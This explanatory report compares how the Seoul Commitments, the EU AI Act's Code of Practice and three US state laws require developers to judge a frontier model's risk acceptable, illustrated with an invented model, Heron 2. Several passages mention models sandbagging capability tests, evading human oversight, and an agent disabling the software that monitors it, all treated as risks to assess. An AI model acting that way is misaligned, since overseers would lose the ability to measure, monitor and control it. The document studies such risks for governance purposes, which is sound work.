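# How frontier AI rules require developers to judge a model's overall risk acceptable

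## What does it mean to declare a model's risk acceptable, and which rules ask for it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such models can do. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests it for severe dangers, adds protections, and decides whether the remaining danger is low enough to go ahead. Since 2024, five sets of rules have addressed that decision: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul, the European Union's AI Act with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. All of them leave the decision to the developer, but they differ on how the developer must make it and on whether the developer must judge each danger separately, the model as a whole, or both.

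### A model with two dangers

A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack starts with evaluations, which are structured tests of the model. For biology, it might give novices a laboratory planning task, let half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. For cyberattacks, it might put the model in a simulated company network and measure how far it gets into the network. These tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Other evaluations measure propensity, meaning what the model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its users or evading human oversight.

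Suppose the biology test shows that the model gives novices real help. The company then adds safeguards, which the legal texts mostly call mitigations. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and perhaps limits access to customers it has vetted. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the other safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. Some people will still get past the filters, and some of them will know how to use the answers they get. "Risk" here covers both the probability and the severity of harm, as it does in the AI Act.

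Residual risk is never zero, so the company sets acceptance criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the risk is low enough. One common form is the risk tier, a measurable level of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. For example, a tier could be "The model gives a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen", and the company might list the safeguards that any model at that level needs. The acceptance determination is the company's decision, after applying the criteria to the evidence, about whether the risk is acceptable. Tests miss things and people learn to defeat filters, so a careful company also builds in a safety margin by assuming that the model is somewhat more capable, and the filter somewhat less effective, than the tests showed.

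Writing the criteria first makes it harder for a company to change them unnoticed. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk under the EU Code, but that fixing the criteria beforehand keeps them from adjusting that level just before a release. This is a little too strong, because a company can still rewrite its criteria. However, the Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a log of how and why the company changed its framework (its standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks), and California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

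### Combining within a risk and across risks

By now the company has a pile of findings, and it faces two separate jobs of putting them together.

For biology alone, the company has the results of the novice study, some measure of how often the filter fails, its security team's opinion about theft, and perhaps evidence on the model's own tendencies. Its case for safety will rest on one or more separate arguments for the same claim. One argument might be that the model cannot give serious help. Another might be that it could, but the safeguards would stop it. For harms that a model might cause on its own initiative, a third might be that it has no tendency to try. Joining such arguments into one judgment about biological harm is combining within a risk.

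Declaring a model's risk acceptable takes more than listing the evidence. Someone has to decide how much each piece supports the others. A single cleverly disguised question might defeat both the refusal training and the filter, so the two together may be worth little more than one. A low score on a capability test is weak evidence of low risk if the model detected the test and lowered its performance in response, which the Code's glossary includes in its definition of deception.

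Now suppose the company does all this for biology, does it again for cyberattacks, and finds each risk acceptable. To judge the whole model, it has to combine across risks, which means moving from judgments on different kinds of harm to a single judgment on the model. It could adopt the rule that a model passes when every separate risk passes. This model would then pass, and the company would never have to estimate the total risk. Or it could estimate how likely the model is to contribute to some catastrophe, by whatever route, and decide whether that total is tolerable. Combining across risks is difficult partly because harms such as an outbreak, a damaged power grid and a manipulated election have no obvious common measure.

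### What a rule can demand

A government that wants developers to make this judgment properly has several things it can require, and legal prose tends to run them together.

A rule can require *criteria*, meaning the company must write down in advance what would count as too much risk. It can require a *process*, meaning the company must run evaluations, review its safeguards and perhaps consult outsiders, whatever the result. It can require a *decision rule*, which ties the result to an action, in the form "do not release the model if its risk fails the criteria". It can also require *disclosure*, meaning the company must tell a regulator or the public what it did and what it found.

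Each of these requirements leaves a gap on its own. Under a process requirement alone, the company in the example could run its biology tests, record that the risk was intolerable, and still release the model. Under a decision rule without criteria, it could not release a model whose risk was unacceptable, but it could wait until the release decision to define "unacceptable". A disclosure requirement would permit either course, as long as the company disclosed it truthfully.

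California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a specified tier, that commitment becomes legally binding, even though legislators did not write it. A vaguer commitment is also binding, but only as written.

Any of the four demands can apply to each risk separately, to the whole model, or to both. For example, a rule might call for criteria for each risk but a published justification for the model overall. So for each instrument, we need to establish which demands it makes and at which level.

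### The Seoul Commitments

The oldest of the instruments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is voluntary. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced in May 2024 that 16 organizations had agreed to it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text and the list of signatories, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each organization promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The commitments apply to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", with no numerical cutoff.

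### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act is the binding text in the EU. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act uses this term for risk that is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that others build on those models.

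The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes those duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The summary does not set a level of acceptable risk or require the provider to declare one. CSET's list of the same duties contains no such standard either, and CSET found it unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. Without a stated end point, a company cannot know when it has mitigated enough.

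The commitment to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable comes from the Code. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). One of its three chapters, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk. In that chapter, signatories commit to set acceptance criteria, determine whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are.

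The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission states in its questions and answers on the Code that it "does not impose obligations". The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A company that declines to sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55, and must persuade the Commission that its alternative means of compliance are adequate. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of 21 full signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

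Signing the Code makes compliance with the Act easier to show, but a regulator could still find that a signatory had failed to assess or mitigate a risk. Under the Code's own objectives, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET described a stronger "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would take adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act, but the Code's wording deserves more weight here than a commentator's interpretation.

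The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement by fines began a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

### Three state laws

Among American states, California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed the legislature's amendment to it on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois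 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though some duties, including an outside audit, don't begin until 2028.

These laws concern catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The amended New York law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition.

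In the earlier example of the company with two dangers, expert-level help with a biological weapon clearly fits the state definition. The cyberattack fits only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so on the statute's wording, a model that helps a human criminal write intrusion code falls outside that part of the definition. The Code's category of cyber offence does cover such help, because it includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. The same test result can therefore count toward the judgment under the EU Code but not under the California statute.

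### Who has to make the judgment

Coverage under the binding laws depends mainly on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the EU, more than 10²³ operations is a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A provider may argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that has them. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had pressed for this. They wrote the chapter for an expected 5 to 15 companies, and warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years.

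The three states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California and New York count both the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. Mondaq (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The states require a framework only from a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

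Under these thresholds, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside all three state laws. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer in California, so it must publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but not how it judges catastrophic risk.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Legal force | Dates |
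|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 original signatories; no compute threshold | Voluntary | Announced May 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Binding | Applies from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026; older models by August 2, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with Article 55 | Published July 10, 2025 |
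| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duties only above $500 million in revenue | Binding | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Binding | Amended March 27, 2026; in effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Binding | Signed July 6, 2026; in effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

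## Do the Seoul Commitments ask for one overall judgment?

The Seoul Commitments call for one decision on each model, but they don't require a judgment of the model's total risk. A company that signs sets thresholds for severe risks, checks whether the model's risks will stay below them once safeguards are in place, and goes ahead with the model only if they will. The commitments don't require it to add up the risk that remains below the thresholds.

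### The test in paragraphs I to V

The text that AGORA reproduces has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first five deal with risk. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their safeguards work. They should also consider evaluation results, including those of outside testers and governments where appropriate.

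This is the closest the Commitments come to requiring companies to combine evidence within a risk. A company can't rely on a capability test alone, because it must also consider its safeguards and the setting. But it only has to "consider" them. Suppose novices get twice as far on a biology task with the model as with a search engine, and the company's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. The company must consider both figures, but the Commitments don't specify whether the filter makes up for the novices' gain, or how sure the company should be of either figure.

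Paragraph II covers the acceptance criteria. Companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They assess whether a model has crossed any of them and monitor how close it has come. They also explain how they chose the thresholds, seek input from trusted actors such as their home governments, and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose intolerable risk.

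Under paragraph III, companies describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds. Paragraph IV sets the decision rule that a company develops or deploys a model further only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph V commits companies to keep improving their ability to do all this, including how they define thresholds.

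Both "risks" and "thresholds" are plural in the decision rule, so the natural reading is that a model passes when each of its risks is below the relevant threshold. A model just under the limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would then pass, as would a model far below all three. Companies must track how close a model is to a breach, but being close to several thresholds at once has no consequence.

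A company may do more, such as setting one of its thresholds for the whole model, but the Commitments do not require it.

### What can count as a threshold

A closing note in the Commitments lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts, or other relevant factors. The only condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

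Two signatories can therefore both follow the Commitments while measuring different things. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives examples from the frameworks in force that December. A model crossed Amazon's threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. xAI's criterion for biology and chemistry was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This measures how often the model refuses rather than what it can do, so a model with enough knowledge to cross Amazon's threshold could meet xAI's criterion by refusing often enough.

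Capability thresholds also fit the decision rule awkwardly. Paragraph IV compares *residual* risks with the thresholds, but a filter doesn't change what the underlying model can do, so a model that crosses a capability threshold is still over it after the company adds the filter. The company therefore needs a second standard, for how good the safeguards must be once a model has crossed the threshold, and the Commitments leave that standard to the company.

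Signatories dealt with this in different ways. According to the March 2025 edition of METR's survey, OpenAI's framework at the time scored each category of risk a second time after mitigation, and the company could deploy only models that then scored "medium" or below. Anthropic paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. OpenAI's second score is closer to the residual risk that paragraph IV describes, although someone still has to judge how far the safeguards lower the risk.

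Some of the experts who welcomed the Commitments wanted more uniformity than others. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release that announced them, quotes Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, as saying that thresholds need to be interoperable across companies. It also quotes Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, who praised the flexibility to change as the field evolves. The companies got that flexibility, which probably made it easier for 16 organizations to agree on one text, but it also means that "below the threshold" has no common meaning among them.

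### Which companies published a framework

Signatories had until the February 2025 AI summit in France to publish their frameworks. Four more companies joined the original 16, and 12 of the 20 have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarized its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices.

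METR counted the same 12 frameworks in March and December 2025, so the number did not grow in the months after the deadline. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading AI companies on safety, still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

The two editions of METR's survey show how many of the 12 frameworks contained the main parts of the Seoul test:

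| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |

Every signatory had promised to halt development or deployment in the extreme case. But in December 2025, METR found that the frameworks of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA set no conditions for halting deployment, and that those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI set none for halting development.

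### Thresholds of capability and thresholds of risk

METR defines a capability threshold as the point at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A risk threshold would instead limit the expected harm, for example by capping the yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

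METR's survey covers nine common elements, none of which is a limit on a model's total risk. An individual framework could still have one, since METR was cataloguing what the frameworks share.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, looked for risk thresholds more directly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a combination of probability and severity, and no company did. OpenAI, which came as close as any, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it gave no probability it would accept. On risk tolerance as a whole,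 every company scored below 25%.

Some of these gaps are in areas that the Seoul Commitments specifically cover. Paragraph II requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, with input from trusted outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented how it set its risk tolerance, and that almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. Paragraph III requires companies to show how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. On a similar criterion, Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less.

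The scores are low partly because SaferAI developed its own standard and set it high. They also measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more in practice. But the companies' central promise at Seoul was to publish a framework, so it is fair to assess them on these documents.

Without risk thresholds, signatories' frameworks don't contain the estimates needed to combine risks into an overall judgment. A company could at least try to combine estimated probabilities of catastrophe from each danger, but it can't add descriptions of capabilities, such as "gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen" and "cannot yet attack a well-defended network by itself".

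### Pledges that companies have dropped or weakened

Anthropic has made the clearest change. Earlier versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed that language, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI.

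The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

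The earlier pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Partly for that reason, and partly because they already doubted that the company would ever pause, Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics when Anthropic dropped the pledge. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

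They also report the argument that, under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The Seoul test in Paragraph IV creates the same incentive, because the company that would face the consequences of a breach also decides whether one has occurred.

Anthropic, a signatory, has replaced its threshold pledge with published Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The Seoul Commitments never required this overall judgment. But the judgment comes with no rule for when Anthropic must stop. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic could find the risk unacceptably high in a report and still justify deployment.

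Whether this breaks the Seoul promise depends on a sentence near the start of the Commitments. It allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as the science does, if the companies publicly explain their reasons. The promise to halt is in paragraph IV, so the wording seems to let a company withdraw it with a public explanation, which Anthropic gave. A strict reader could instead take the sentence to cover only methods, which would leave the promise to halt in place.

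Three other signatories have moved in the same direction, according to the expert panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers said OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid. The evidence for these three is thinner than for Anthropic because it is mainly brief judgments by reviewers.

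METR's December 2025 survey had found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. This is consistent with the panel's view, because a framework can contain both a halting condition and a clause that loosens it. Stelling and colleagues found "marginal risk" clauses in the 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Paragraph IV has no such exception. Meta's criterion for stopping development required that a model "uniquely enable" a threat, so a capability that other tools already offered might not count. Under clauses like these, the risk a company accepts at a given threshold can rise as the rest of the industry becomes less careful.

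### The governments' promise of shared thresholds

Governments planned to develop part of the common standard that the Commitments lacked. On May 22, 2024, a day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They said such risks could come from models that help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight. China took part in the discussions but isn't listed as a signatory.

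The UK government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Ministers were more cautious in the statement itself, writing that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. They did not commit to adopting any. They also planned to define when risks become *severe*, which is different from deciding how much residual risk is acceptable, and they did not mention combining several risks into a total.

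The plan has had little visible effect on how companies set their thresholds. In March 2025, a month after the French summit, METR noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The frameworks in its December survey still relied on thresholds each company had chosen for itself.

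## What must a developer decide under the EU Code of Practice?

The EU Code of Practice also lets each signatory choose its own thresholds, but it regulates their use much more closely than the Seoul Commitments do. A signatory must write acceptance criteria for every systemic risk it identifies, test the model, apply the criteria with a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risk is not acceptable. It must also give its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must judge each risk acceptable, as well as the "overall systemic risk", but the Code doesn't define that phrase or provide a method for assessing the overall risk.

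*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a full assessment in four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyzes each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this at least once before it releases the model. An invented model, Heron 2, will illustrate the steps. Its developer has signed the Code and already sells a weaker model, Heron 1. The figures for both models are also invented.

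### What the framework must contain beforehand

Measure 1.1 requires the company to describe and justify its acceptance criteria in its framework, including its risk tiers, and to outline the safeguards needed at each tier. The company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, if Heron 1 reached the second tier for biology, the company might predict a third-tier model between March and October of the following year. It must state the assumptions behind the forecast, and the AI Office can later compare the forecast with what happened.

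The framework also sets out when during development the company will run lighter tests, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. It names who in the company is responsible for managing risk, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

The Code requires a company to set its criteria before it judges whether a model's risk is acceptable, but not before it sees test results. The company must approve the framework containing those criteria within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Neither deadline depends on when the company tests the model. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a company that notified the Commission late could settle its criteria after seeing many of its results.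 It could also revise older criteria at that stage, as long as it logged the change.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
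- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk counts as systemic only if it meets the AI Act's definition, which requires, among other things, that the risk be specific to the most capable models.

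Suppose the company considers two possible risks for Heron 2. One is harm to public mental health, because people may come to depend on long, persuasive conversations that weaker models can't sustain. The other is sexual images of real people made without their consent. The company keeps the mental health risk and drops the images because much weaker models can already make them. The AI Office might disagree, since the Code lists such images among the examples companies should consider. If the company drops a risk at this stage, it sets no acceptance criteria for that risk and doesn't consider it in the final determination.

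The company also has to assess versions of Heron 2 that it will never sell, such as one on its own servers that never refuses a request. In the Code's glossary, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards.

Next, the company writes scenarios for each risk. For biology, it might imagine four people with undergraduate training, €50,000 and six months, who try to grow a known pathogen. For loss of control, it might imagine Heron 2 working as a coding agent inside the company and disabling the software that monitors it. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, but the company's choices affect its later steps. When it tests Heron 2, it must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in its scenarios could. A scenario with unskilled attackers therefore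 permits a weaker test than one with a well-funded laboratory.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

For each risk, the company gathers background information such as forecasts and records of past incidents. It then evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations whose results are accurate within the test, remain valid outside it, and are reproducible. Testers must use methods that minimize the chance that the model will hide its abilities. Testers must also match the conditions of actual use, so if customers will run Heron 2 with a web browser and a code editor, the testers need to give it both.

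Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluators. A company that finds none can still go ahead, but it must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The Code also gives some guidance on combining evidence within a risk. The more a company's determination depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. If the company argues that Heron 2 could help a novice make a weapon but the filter would block that help, it needs to test the filter with a long and determined attack. If it argues that Heron 2 can't give that help at all, a lighter test may be enough. The Code doesn't specify how much confidence two such arguments should provide together.

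Requiring both probability and severity goes further than most frameworks under the Seoul Commitments went, but the company can express the estimate in almost any form. For cyber offence, each of these would be allowed:

- "moderate"
- "probability: unlikely; impact: high"
- "a 1–3% yearly chance of €500 million to €2 billion in damage"

A reader can use the last estimate to calculate an expected loss of between €5 million (1% of €500 million) and €60 million (3% of €2 billion) a year, but cannot do this with the other two. A company that rates every risk "moderate" has complied with the Code, but has no figures to add together.

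### Writing the acceptance criteria

Measure 4.1, which contains the central decision, normally requires the company to define risk tiers for each identified risk. The tiers must be measurable and describe what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. They may also include the model's propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures.

For biology, the company might base its tiers on a study in which novices use Heron 2 to plan a laboratory procedure:

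| Tier | Capability | Safeguards the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novices complete under 40% of the steps | Refusal training |
| 2 | Novices complete 40% to 80% | Refusal training; filters on inputs and outputs |
| 3 | Novices complete over 80% | All of the above; advanced biology for vetted customers only; stronger protection of the weights |
| 4 | Trained biologists can design a pathogen worse than any known one | No release until the company has developed new safeguards |

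The capability condition rules out some criteria that the Seoul Commitments allowed, such as xAI's 2025 limit on how often its model answered restricted queries. Under the Code, a signatory can add a refusal rate to a risk tier for biology but can't use one in place of a measure of capability.

The scale must always include a tier that the model hasn't reached. If a future Heron 3 reached tier 4, the company would have to add a tier 5 that describes something worse. A model could pass several tiers and still be acceptable, because each tier brings its own safeguards. The company therefore also needs a rule for using the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

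Measure 4.1 requires the company to describe how it will use its risk tiers to decide whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. For biology, the company could say in one sentence that the risk is acceptable if every safeguard required at the model's tier is in place and works as well as the framework specifies.

The company must then justify how using the criteria this way "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. This is harder, because it has to explain why a model that passes its rule is safe enough. It might argue that the tier 2 safeguards, together with the practical difficulty of laboratory work, keep the yearly chance that Heron 2 contributes to a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 100,000, and that society should tolerate a chance that small.

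The Code sets no level of acceptable risk, despite the strong word "ensures." The company could have picked 1 in 1,000, or avoided numbers entirely. It must justify its choice in writing, and the Code's recitals call for reading every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. On that reading, criteria so loose that any model would pass would be hard to justify. The company can still choose from a wide range of criteria between those and very strict ones.

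### Criteria other than tiers

A company can use criteria other than tiers for a risk only if tiers don't suit the risk and it isn't one of the four specified risks.

Heron 2's risk to public mental health could qualify for criteria other than tiers, because the harm would come from a very large number of ordinary conversations and is hard to divide into tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities. The company might instead sample 10,000 conversations a month with users in distress, and call the risk acceptable if Heron 2 discourages the user from seeking help in fewer than five of them. The Code requires tiers to be measurable but requires other criteria only to be "appropriate", so the company could have chosen a much vaguer criterion.

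Harmful manipulation is a specified risk, so the company has to write a capability tier for it, even though such a tier is awkward to write. How far a model can change people's beliefs depends on the audience and on how many people it reaches.

### Adding a safety margin

When it applies the criteria, the company must take into account at least everything it learned in identifying and analyzing the risks. It can't leave out an awkward test result, though it can decide how much weight to give it. It must also build in a safety margin that suits the risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

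- The sources of risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because people get around them or switch them off.

Suppose novices using Heron 2 complete 64% of the steps, below the 80% at which tier 3 begins. But Heron 1 gained 9 points in the six months after its release as users gave it better tools, and outside evaluators got 8 points more from it than the company's own testers had. If the company adds both gains to Heron 2's score as allowances, it gets 64 + 9 + 8 = 81%, which puts Heron 2 in tier 3. If it instead treats the two as independent random errors, the combined allowance is √(9² + 8²), or about 12 points, so Heron 2 scores about 76% and stays in tier 2.

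The same evidence can therefore put the model in either tier. Simple addition is easier to defend here because both figures describe shortfalls in the same direction, rather than random errors that might cancel out. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and doesn't specify which method to use.

The company accounts for doubts about its safeguards at a different point in the calculation. If the filter stops 96% of dangerous requests in testing, 40 of every 1,000 reach the model. If the company assumes that users will find ways around the filter and reduce its success rate to 88%, that number triples to 120.

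### If the answer is no

The company adds the allowances and treats Heron 2 as a tier 3 model. The model has only the tier 2 safeguards, so the biology risk isn't acceptable by the company's own criteria.

Under Measure 4.2, the company can proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, it must first add safeguards, repeat the assessment and do whatever else is necessary to make or keep the risks acceptable. It may have to delay the release, restrict it through licenses and limits on use, or withdraw or recall a model already on the market.

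For Heron 2, the company limits advanced biology to vetted customers and strengthens its protection of the weights. The Code already required it to guard against attackers such as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. (The Code waives the security requirements for a model less capable than one that anybody can download.) The company can keep its manipulation study because it doesn't have to redo work that remains valid, but it must return to the first step and look for risks again. This is sensible because new safeguards can create new weaknesses. For example, attackers now have a reason to steal a vetted customer's password. In the second round, the company finds the biology risk acceptable.

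The Code doesn't limit how many times a company can revise and retest its safeguards. If a company adjusts its filter after each failed test until the filter passes, the filter may block only those testers' attacks. The Code requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attack and test results that hold outside the test. Both are good reasons to bring in new attackers each round, but the Code doesn't explicitly require it.

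Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale, but the company doesn't have to complete its first full assessment until just before it puts the model on the market. Until then, it must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it chooses. A bad result should lead to a deeper assessment. Unless that happens, the company could use Heron 2 internally for months before making a full determination, even though its own loss-of-control scenario takes place inside the company.

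### Whether a competitor's model can change the answer

Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competition. But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a signatory with a "marginal risk" clause like those in the 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks could judge a risk acceptable because a rival's model already poses it.

The AI Office addressed these clauses on July 17, 2026, at a meeting of the signatory taskforce it chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), in the German trade magazine Digital Magazin, reports that the Office also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

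The AI Office has thus narrowed the clauses without rejecting them. The word "acceptable" is still a problem, because a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make Heron 2 any safer. With both on the market, the total danger may be higher than with either alone. A company that relies on such a clause should at least have to show why the extra harm from its own model is small, and it can't do that by comparing capabilities.

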